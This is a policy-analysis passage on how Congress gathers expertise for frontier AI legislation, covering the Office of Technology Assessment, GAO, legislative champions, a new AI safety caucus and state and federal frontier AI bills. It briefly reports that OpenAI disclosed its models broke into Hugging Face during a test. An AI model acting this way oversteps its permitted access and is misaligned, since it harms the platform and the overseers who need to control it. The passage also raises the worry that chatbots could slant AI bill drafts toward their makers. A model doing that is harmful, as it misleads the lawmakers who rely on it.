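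The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Careful studies and outside review could take 18 months or more, and some reports came out after Congress had made its decision. Such delays would be a serious problem for AI, because a study of which models are dangerous could be out of date before the review was finished. Congress could reasonably wait a year for a good answer to questions that change more slowly, such as whether a developer should be allowed to choose its own evaluator.

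Critics also accused OTA of bias, especially over the missile-defence paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in 1984 that at least one OTA division had put discrediting President Reagan's missile shield ahead of balanced analysis. Reviewers Gibbons had chosen defended the paper, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to the shield. Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, later said OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. Heritage still praised OTA's usual quality controls as about as careful as those of similar agencies.

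This dispute is hard to settle from the record because even an honest technical finding can help one party. A report that current tests can't reveal dangerous abilities would help supporters of licensing, while one that found the danger exaggerated would help their opponents. An evenly split board can check that both sides get a hearing, but it can't make a finding politically neutral. Richard Sclove wrote for the Wilson Center, a research institute, that analysts make value judgements even in choosing which effects of a technology to study. In an AI study, they would also have to decide how much weight to give a small chance of catastrophe.

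People who want to revive OTA disagree about why it closed. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames a conservative movement hostile to independent advice, while the Federation of American Scientists says too few members used the office. Both can be true, since a party that wanted to cut congressional spending could more easily abolish an agency that mostly served committee chairs than one that answered every member's questions. The second explanation is more useful to anyone designing a successor, because they can give more members a reason to use it but can't prevent a hostile majority.

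Nobody has measured whether OTA led to better laws. Its supporters cite reports that informed debates and statutes, but they can't show what Congress would have passed without those reports.

### What the surviving agencies do on AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gradually took over part of OTA's work. Congress gave it $500,000 for a trial study in 2002. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology team with 49 staff and planned to expand the team to between 100 and 140.

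In 2021 GAO published a framework for checking how federal agencies govern and monitor their AI systems. In April 2025 it assessed the effects of generative AI on people and the environment, and found that companies generally don't report details of their energy and water use. GAO has broad rights to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see private developers' records. It can therefore help Congress check whether the Commerce Department could enforce a frontier AI law, but it is less able to find out what an unreleased model can do.

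The Congressional Research Service answers questions from any congressional office, often in confidence, and publishes reports that explain AI policy and compare ways to regulate AI. An aide drafting a bill can ask how other statutes define a developer or what powers an agency already has. The service doesn't test AI models. It also doesn't recommend policies, which helps it keep both parties' trust.

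In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening both agencies and adding a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit experts and watch for coming technologies. It didn't assess whether to revive OTA, because it thought Congress had clearly chosen GAO for the job. In July 2026 a national commission on biotechnology published similar proposals as draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's science team permanent by law, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create an adviser's office to direct members to the right expert in the existing agencies. The commission was still looking for members to sponsor the bills.

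### A new office with no stated budget

Even technically trained members of Congress need help with subjects outside their training. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), which announced H.R. 10946, Representative Sean Casten said he could evaluate energy technologies but did not have the same expertise in cybersecurity. Four Democrats and one Republican introduced the bill on 29 October 2026. It would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology.

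*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that a revived technology office in Congress would have to answer questions within two weeks. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. A 2019 version of the bill would have let any member request an assessment and made final reports public, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

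These changes respond to the old complaints but could cause new problems. An expert can't interview developers, consult opposing specialists and arrange outside review in two weeks, so many of the answers will resemble what the Congressional Research Service already provides, reviving the charge of duplication. One way to avoid this would be to give members a quick answer and let committees order a longer study when a question requires one. Staff on leave from an AI company would bring current knowledge but might favor the employer they plan to return to. Like a fellowship, a one-year term could end before a two-year Congress finishes work on a bill.

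The bill doesn't specify a budget for the office. The latest funding request was for $6 million, and Representative Mark Takano asked appropriators for the same amount in April 2024 (Takano, 2024, *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano*). That is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget in 2019 dollars, even before adjusting for later inflation. If each expert cost $200,000 a year including overheads, $6 million would pay for 30, who would have to cover everything from fusion to gene editing. The House voted for the same amount in 2019, but the final spending law left it out.

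H.R. 10946 had only about two months to pass before it would expire with the Congress, and similar bills in earlier Congresses didn't advance. If its sponsors have to try again in 2027, the Democrats among them will be in the majority, which may help. But OTA's history suggests the sponsors should also keep Republican support.

The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) argues for the new office partly on the grounds that AI companies' lobbyists were already taking draft bills around Congress. Max Moran cites a count of roughly 350 lobbyists at six of the largest technology companies, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Thirty experts could not match that volume of work, but they could check the lobbyists' most important claims. They would be most useful to members who hadn't already decided which side to believe.

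*Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, recommends both a new OTA and a stronger science team at GAO, each with its own specialities. For AI, GAO could examine whether agencies can enforce the law, and the new OTA could study the technology. Congress could get some of this benefit sooner by enlarging GAO's team, because that team already has staff, a budget and working relationships with committees.

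### Britain's smaller version

Britain's Parliament has had a similar body, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989. It serves both chambers, and its board includes members of each as well as outside scientists. The office is best known for four-page briefings, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on three-month fellowships write many of them. Legislators can read a briefing this short before a debate, which is a good answer to the complaint that OTA's reports were too long and too late.

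But the British office does an easier job than the one Congress needs done, so it is better evidence for a quick briefing service than for a drafting team. British government lawyers draft most of the bills that Parliament passes, and members mainly have to question and amend them. A member of Congress may have to produce a whole frontier AI bill, and a short briefing is not enough to define its terms or design its enforcement.

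### AI tools from the companies Congress may regulate

Congressional offices also use AI to make up for missing staff, and some aides now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Politico report that error-riddled AI drafts were overwhelming the House's drafting lawyers. Some of the lawyers said that fixing these drafts took longer than writing a bill, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). Aides who save time with a chatbot may just be giving the lawyers more work, and by Burke's figures the lawyers' office was already preparing about four bills a week per lawyer in 2023–24.

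A chatbot's polished draft can also hide a mistake in substance, such as a definition of "developer" that is far too broad. An aide who knows the field could use the chatbot better by asking it for examples of who would fall under the definition, then checking them. The tools probably help experts most, so they don't remove the need to hire experts.

McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate aides could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. Critics in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) think politicians can't understand how fast AI is changing if they don't use it. They have a point, because someone who has watched an AI agent carry out a long task will find it easier to write a rule for agents. But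 using a product reveals little about what its developer found in safety tests. The Senate also has reason to be careful about giving an agent access to files that contain constituents' private information.

A frontier AI bill would regulate the companies that sell these tools. In August 2025, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. Under the theory of legislative subsidy, this offer resembles a simple grant, so it would be an inefficient way to lobby on AI.

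The advice the tools give on AI bills is more worrying. A company that deliberately trained its chatbot to draft lenient rules would risk a scandal, but a chatbot could also pick up that bias unintentionally. Chatbots learn partly from published text, and AI companies and their lawyers have published a great deal about how to regulate AI. An office without an AI specialist may not notice a slanted clause, just as it may miss one in a lobbyist's draft. An aide might also put confidentiality at risk by pasting an unreleased bill into a product made by a company the bill would regulate. Whether anyone at the company could read it depends on the contract and the product's settings.

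The House could test the tools for bias fairly cheaply by asking several companies' models to draft the same clauses, such as those on who chooses a developer's evaluator and when an official can stop a release. Specialists who didn't know which model had written each draft could then compare the drafts with the companies' published positions. If a model's drafts consistently favoured its maker's position, aides would know which clauses to write themselves.

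## What an elected champion adds

Only elected members, not aides or chatbots, can introduce a bill, vote on it or promise colleagues something in return for their support. These powers matter most on issues with few natural backers. Farmers will notice if their representative neglects farm subsidies. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit almost everyone, but voters wouldn't see the disaster that was avoided, so no group of them would know to thank the member responsible. Many members may therefore be willing to vote for a frontier AI bill but not to give up anything else for it.

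### What only a member can do

Any member can introduce a bill, which gives colleagues a text to support and a committee something to consider. But House members introduce about 10,000 bills in each Congress, so introducing one achieves little by itself.

A member's vote counts for much more in committee than on the floor, because a committee has a few dozen members rather than 435. Committee members can also change the text. The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills at one markup in 2026, and House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists the 30 proposed amendments. The committee adopted 19 of them, including eight that replaced a bill's whole text, and rejected two. Members withdrew the other nine. A member may withdraw an amendment in return for the chair's promise to work on the problem later.

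Members can also trade support, which only works if they have different priorities. In this invented example, an AI champion values an AI testing clause at 10 and a dam at 3, while a colleague values the clause at 2 and the dam at 8. Backing either project uses 4 units of a member's political capital, and each project needs both votes. Without a deal, each member backs only their own project and both projects fail. With a deal, the champion gains 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 and the colleague gains 2 + 8 − 8 = 2. A member who valued the clause at only 3 would lose 2 by making the same deal, so the clause would fail even though both members mildly liked it. An aide can work out the terms of a trade, but the member has to value the clause enough to back the dam in return.

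A member can also refuse to support party leaders until they make a concession. This threat is weaker when the party has a larger majority. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024, so three defectors could defeat a bill that every Democrat opposed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in that month's election, so at least 42 of them would have to defect to defeat a bill that every Republican opposed.

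Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn used this power in 2025, when her party's budget bill would have penalised states for regulating AI. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' rights, and she accepted a compromise but then abandoned it. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

Opponents of AI bills can hold out too. In June 2024 Senator Dick Durbin tried to pass the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against nonconsensual AI-generated pornography, through a quick procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. Axios (2024) reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis objected. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

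A member can try again after a defeat. The Senate passed Durbin's bill a month after Lummis's objection, but the House didn't, and the bill expired with that Congress. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and the Senate passed the new version in January 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*. Some sponsors come back with a smaller bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July 2026, as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Aides can do the redrafting, but they stay in Congress for two or three years on average, while the average House member has served for more than eight.

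### Why it might matter who wins

These powers help an AI bill only if the member who holds them cares about AI. If voters could make any winner care, it would hardly matter whom they elected. The standard economic account of elections, which goes back to Anthony Downs in 1957, comes close to that view. In it, two candidates who care only about winning both promise the policy the median voter prefers, and the winner carries it out.

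*An economic model of representative democracy* (Besley and Coate, 1997) assumes instead that nothing forces a winner to keep a promise. In its citizen-candidate model, people first decide whether to run for office, which is costly, and then everyone votes. The winner no longer needs votes, so they choose the policy they personally prefer. Voters foresee this, so they ignore promises and judge candidates by what they think each one wants.

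Suppose voters' views are spread evenly along a scale from 0, no duties on AI developers, to 10, very strict duties. In Downs's account, both candidates promise 5 and the winner delivers 5. In the citizen-candidate model, a candidate who prefers 2 and one who prefers 8 can each get half the vote, and the public ends up with either 2 or 8. If everyone votes for the nearest candidate, a moderate at 5 who enters the race loses, winning only the 30% of voters between 3.5 and 6.5 while the other two candidates get 35% each.

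In the 1995 draft of their paper, Besley and Coate separate what politicians want from what they can do. Each citizen has preferences among policies and a set of policies they could carry out if elected, which depends on their competence. If the job takes no special skill, elections in the model always lead to an efficient policy, meaning no other feasible policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. When competence varies, the results are less reassuring. For example, voters may prefer a less able candidate who shares their aims. In these terms, a champion is someone with strong preferences about AI, and technical training widens the range of workable laws the champion could write.

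Elections may offer some protection against capture. *Lobbying and welfare in a representative democracy* (Besley and Coate, 1997) adds lobbyists to the same model and shows that they may have little or no effect on policy, because voters can elect someone whose views offset the pressure. On the scale above, voters who want 5 and expect developers' lobbyists to pull policy down by 2 could elect a candidate who prefers 7. To do this, voters must know roughly how far lobbyists will move policy, which is a lot to expect on a subject as technical as AI.

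The model also assumes that one policymaker decides alone, whereas a House member has one vote among 435. Repeated elections weaken its main assumption, since a politician who breaks a promise may lose votes at the next election. How much winners follow their own views is an empirical question.

### Close elections as an experiment

In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked whether voters change how politicians behave or merely choose between them. Simply comparing districts that elect Democrats with districts that elect Republicans can't answer this, because the districts differ in many other ways. The economists therefore looked at House districts where one party had barely won the previous election. Which party wins by a few votes is almost random, so the districts that Democrats barely won should resemble those they barely lost. The two groups did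 look alike in income, racial composition, size and location.

The party that won the coin toss then entered the next election with the advantage of holding the seat. If voters push politicians towards the centre, a party in a stronger position can afford to be more partisan, while its weaker rival has to compromise. A stronger position for Democrats should therefore move both parties' candidates to the left. If winners simply follow their own views, a stronger position should change who wins but not how either candidate would vote in office. Lee and colleagues split the overall effect on the next winner's voting record into these two parts:

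> overall effect = (rise in the chance that a Democrat wins) × (gap between the parties' records) + (change in how each party's candidates would vote)

Lee and colleagues used votes from 1946 to 1995 to score legislators from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more liberal records. Where Democrats had barely won the previous election, the next winner scored about 21 points higher than where they had barely lost. Holding the seat raised a Democrat's chance of winning the next election by about 48 percentage points, and the two parties' scores were about 48 points apart. The change in who won therefore accounts for 0.48 × 48, or about 23 points, which is slightly more than the whole effect and leaves nothing for a change in candidates' positions to explain. They concluded that voters "merely elect policies".

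This is the best evidence that replacing a member can change more than pressuring the current one. But it compares Democrats with Republicans on votes of every kind. Frontier AI divides both parties, so replacing a member of one party with a member of the other might change little. The choice between candidates in the same party's primary may matter more. Lee and colleagues thought that stage might be more influential than the general election, but did not study it. They also measured how members vote, which party leaders try hard to control. Members have more freedom over which bills to write, so a champion's personal views probably matter more there, though they did not test this.

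### Why some members get much more done

A member who cares about an issue may still pass nothing. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), Volden and Wiseman, who created the effectiveness score, attributed much of the difference between members to their positions. Members of the majority party, committee chairs and senior members do better. In the averages that Crosson and colleagues reported, chairs scored more than seven times as high as first-term members, so a newly elected champion will probably be less effective at first.

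Volden and Wiseman also described the habits of members who were unusually effective for their position. These members built their agendas around their own backgrounds and interests and the needs of their districts. They made good use of whatever posts they held, compromised readily, and sought allies well beyond their usual friends. An AI champion's agenda reflects a personal interest almost by definition, but frontier AI is harder to present as a local need, except perhaps in a district with a large AI employer, which might oppose the bill. This evidence is only suggestive, because plenty of unsuccessful members may have had the same habits.

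Knowledge can give a member influence that the effectiveness score doesn't measure. In *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* (2020), Christian Fong argued that members can't master every subject, so they rely on knowledgeable colleagues with whom they already have a relationship. A well-informed member may therefore influence votes on other people's bills. Members can also have friends in both parties, while an aide's knowledge mostly serves one office and aides rarely go to work for the other party.

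### Commitment without training, and the reverse

Some of the House members most active on AI have technical training and others don't.

| Member | Background | Example of work on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Master's degree in AI; founded a video game company | A bill to put the federal AI standards office into law |
| Bill Foster (Democrat) | Doctorate in physics; worked at Fermilab, a national laboratory | An amendment to the AI Security and Innovation Act |
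| Don Beyer (Democrat) | Car dealer; later began a master's degree in machine learning | The bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment |
| Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Congressional aide, then technology executive | The FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Lawyer and county judge | A bill on reporting AI incidents |

Technical training is not necessary to get AI proposals written or approved. Obernolte's bill on the standards office cleared the Science Committee in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. At the markup of ten bills, the committee adopted three amendments from Obernolte, one from Foster, and five from Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who worked in police administration before entering politics. These counts don't show whose amendments were better, since a one-line correction by a physicist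 could matter more than five additions by someone else.

There doesn't seem to be any study of whether technically trained members write sounder bills, though it is reasonable to expect some benefit. A trained member should more easily see that a definition covers a hospital, or notice in a private meeting that a developer's engineer has avoided the question. But training goes out of date. Obernolte earned the AI degree in the 1990s, long before the methods behind today's models were developed, and an aide who left a safety-testing team last year may know more about what a law can require.

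Beyer enrolled in the machine learning course in his seventies, after reaching Congress. This is encouraging for the champion route because it means a committed member can acquire knowledge while in office. But the effect of training is hard to measure if the keenest members are the ones who study, since their bills might be better because they know more or because they work harder on them. The effect is also hard to isolate in joint bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which has one sponsor with an AI degree and one without, both of whom have staff.

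Researchers could borrow the close-election method and compare districts where a technically trained candidate barely won with districts where one barely lost, but such races are probably too rare to tell us much. More practically, they could remove the sponsors' names from a few dozen AI bills and ask experts to score them against the four tests of a sound bill. The comparison would still not separate the effect of members' training from that of their staff's, but it would at least measure quality.

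A member with technical training won't necessarily champion AI legislation. An engineer in Congress may care more about water rights, or may understand frontier models well and conclude that Congress should leave their developers alone. A donor who wants more AI legislation would do better to ask what a candidate plans to work on than what the candidate studied. A donor who mostly wants to keep bad definitions out of bills has more reason to look for technical training, but could probably get that expertise more cheaply by paying for an aide.

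### Eleven bills and no floor vote

Even a member with commitment and training needs a seat on the right committee. Party leaders and their allies largely control these assignments. Beyer sits on the Science Committee and Trahan on Energy and Commerce, both of which handle AI bills, but Moran sits on neither. Members without such a seat can introduce AI bills but can't amend or vote on them in committee.

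The next obstacle is the floor, which none of the eleven bills had reached by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That week, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Beyer, wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asking for immediate action. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), the members wrote that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" on AI oversight, security and transparency. Their count is well above Saxena's eleven, presumably because it covers a longer period or includes more kinds of bill.

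Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, so the House began its recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members would not return until after the November elections. The cancellation may have had nothing to do with AI, but ten of the House's most active members on the subject could not get its leaders to schedule a vote.

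Leaders did find time for one AI issue. On 16 September the House passed a bill to protect residents from the costs of AI data centres. *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026) described the bill as a response to a controversy before the midterms. A day earlier, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) had reported that no vote on regulating AI was likely soon. Voters can see a higher electricity bill, so limiting data centre costs has natural backers that safety testing lacks.

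Members have one formal way around the leadership, a discharge petition, which can force a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign it. Majority-party members seldom sign because doing so openly defies their own leaders, who also influence their committee seats and bills. A champion who seeks signatures is asking colleagues to take that risk for someone else's priority.

None of the eleven bills appears to have had a floor vote by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee and looked ahead to the Congress that convenes in January. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* (2026) listed nine fast-track bills to name post offices, which take little time because hardly anyone objects to them. Any of the eleven bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January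 will expire.

Sponsors who try again in 2027 will deal with different leaders. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Such a committee could let champions work on AI whatever their other assignments. But some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it in November to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea.

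Public pressure may also make leaders more willing to act. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two issues, and the House had already responded to one without voting on the other.

### An attempt to pool champions

On 19 November 2026 George Whitesides and Beyer, both Democrats, and Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of representatives who want Congress to do more about the risks of advanced AI. The three chair the caucus, which had 26 other founding members, including Obernolte, Trahan, Foster and Foushee. Together the 29 made up about 7% of the House. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, noted that seven of the 26 were Republicans, despite the White House's firm opposition to regulating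 AI.

According to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will develop and endorse bills, arrange briefings after AI incidents, connect offices with outside experts, and campaign publicly for AI safety. It also aims to give members outside the relevant committees, such as Moran, a way to contribute. If Fong is right about how influence spreads, the caucus could be useful just by bringing the few members who understand AI into regular contact with colleagues who don't.

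The caucus will need staff. Members can pay for shared staff from their office allowances, but that leaves less for their own aides, so the caucus may be tempted to rely on free outside help. It plans to invite AI developers to brief members after serious incidents. Developers have the facts, but the company responsible for an incident could then be the first to explain it to Congress, so members will need independent experts in the room who can challenge the explanation.

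The caucus can't mark up a bill, issue a subpoena or schedule a vote. It can coordinate its members' votes, but withholding them will give it little power in the next House. Even if all 21 of its Democrats return in January and refuse to support a party-line bill, their party will still have at least 238 votes, 20 more than it needs. The caucus's Republicans may be more valuable. The House's fast-track procedure requires two-thirds of those voting, or 290 if everyone votes, so a bill that every Democrat supports would still need about 31 Republicans, and the caucus has eight.

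## Who wrote the main frontier AI bills, and how well they turned out

Five frontier AI bills are far enough along to show what champions and experts produce together. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

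### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024 with backing from the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

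Critics found real faults in the early versions. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, pointed out that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. In August 2024 he also dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Several of those changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. The company was one of the bill's more useful technical advisers, but it also helped loosen the bill's requirements.

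SB 1047 passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it. In the veto message, which California Legislature's *SB 53* quotes, he accepted the need for safety rules but called this bill "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also argued that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. That has turned out to be a good objection. His complaint that regulation must keep pace with the technology was weaker, because the bill would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from 2027. None of the laws that followed is clearly better at keeping pace.

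### An expert panel and a second bill

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. For about nine months, the state in effect had a research team that no legislative committee could have hired. The group published its final report in June 2025.

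The panel worked for the governor, unlike a fellow, who works for a legislator. Li had opposed SB 1047 in an article for Fortune, so legislators who had voted for the bill could reasonably wonder whether a different panel would have been more supportive of legal liability. But the panel published a draft for comment and gave reasons that anyone could check.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. It dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when the Senate passed it, and Wiener added the frontier rules in July, about three weeks after the panel reported. The 37–0 Senate vote at the top of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) therefore shows little about support for those rules. The table compares the panel's main advice with the law.

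| The panel's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- |
| Make developers disclose more about safety | Large developers publish a safety framework, and new models come with a published report |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report certain risks or violations |
| Collect reports of incidents | Reports to the state's emergency services office |
| Get independent assessments of risk | No audit duty, though large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
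| Keep thresholds up to date | A state department recommends changes to the legislature each year |

The first three recommendations entered the law more or less whole, and the last two only in part. Independent assessment came close to full inclusion. As late as 20 August 2025, California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) described a bill with "reporting and auditing requirements", but the final law had no audits. Industry pressure may explain their removal, since they were probably the most expensive duty on the panel's list. Another possible reason is the practical worry that hardly any firm yet knew how to audit a frontier developer.

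Outside groups and committee staff also contributed to the text. A September analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's "source", meaning the outside groups behind it. The first two had also backed SB 1047. Bennett (2025) prepared the July review for the Assembly's privacy committee, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*. In a hearing transcript from CalMatters, Wiener thanks the chair and her staff and accepts the committee's amendments. These records don't show who wrote which clause.

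The last rewrite of SB 53 received little public scrutiny. The Assembly amended the bill so heavily on 5 September that its rules required the bill to return to the privacy committee. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair then allowed two witnesses on each side two minutes each, a total of eight minutes of prepared testimony on what became the country's first frontier AI law. Legislators who wanted to understand the new text had to rely on the committee's written analysis, which is a good argument for skilled committee staff. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

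### New York and Illinois

New York's champion, state assembly member Alex Bores, has a master's degree in computer science, technical training that Wiener lacked. He wrote the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a more capable one. This closed a loophole that a generalist might not have noticed, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause.

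The June version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it now applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration.

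In July 2026 Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to learn the work but also gives Congress time to override the requirement before any audit takes place.

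### From 269 pages to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members from both parties released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They asked companies, experts and the public for comments before introducing it. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered workforce policy and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. Much of the text came from elsewhere. The draft included several existing bipartisan bills, one of which would give the federal AI standards office a permanent legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

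The draft's least popular part was preemption, which would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", and the group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, DLA Piper noted, although three of the six members who released it were Democrats.

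Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the frontier rules and left out most of the rest. It also made substantial changes beyond those cuts.

The June draft defined a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The July bill uses a test that combines revenue with spending on AI, and it adds a category of very large developers. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Jay Obernolte's office, describes licensed outside organisations that would have checked every large developer. The July bill reserves these checks for very large developers and requires an ordinary audit for the others. It also moves the licensing from the standards office to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

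Preemption became narrower but may last longer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) limits preemption to state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and mentions no expiry date. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. If "new" has legal effect, a court may have to decide whether those laws survive.

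The bill draws a good deal on the state laws it would override. Its definition of catastrophic risk opens with the same words as California's, "a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's". It has New York's 72-hour deadline and an annual audit like Illinois's. Congress has in effect benefited from the drafting work of three state legislatures, much as smaller states do when they copy larger ones.

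The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a markup that month.

### A threshold that can only go up

All the bills whose thresholds are described here start from computing power. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It is much easier to agree on the number of operations than on how dangerous a model is, because a developer can count them before training ends and an inspector can check the count against records. But a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly.

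Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 would need far fewer two years later:

> 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations

The problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the FRONTIER Act still wouldn't cover those models under its wider way of counting.

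A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but its safety framework and incident reports only have to cover its "frontier models". A model just below the threshold could be among the most capable in the world and fall outside both duties. The Act would not apply at all to a rival that had never trained a model above the threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Under Secretary change the threshold, but only to "increase" it. The next paragraph of the bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but an Under Secretary who wanted to do so would have to leave it unchanged and ask Congress for a new law.

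The restriction may be deliberate. A developer planning a training run wants to know that officials can't suddenly bring that run under the Act, and a bill that lets regulators expand their own reach is harder to pass. But the restriction leaves the efficiency clause with little purpose. A compromise would let the Under Secretary lower the threshold after a year's notice, or with approval from an expert panel. The bill already provides for such panels to advise on licences.

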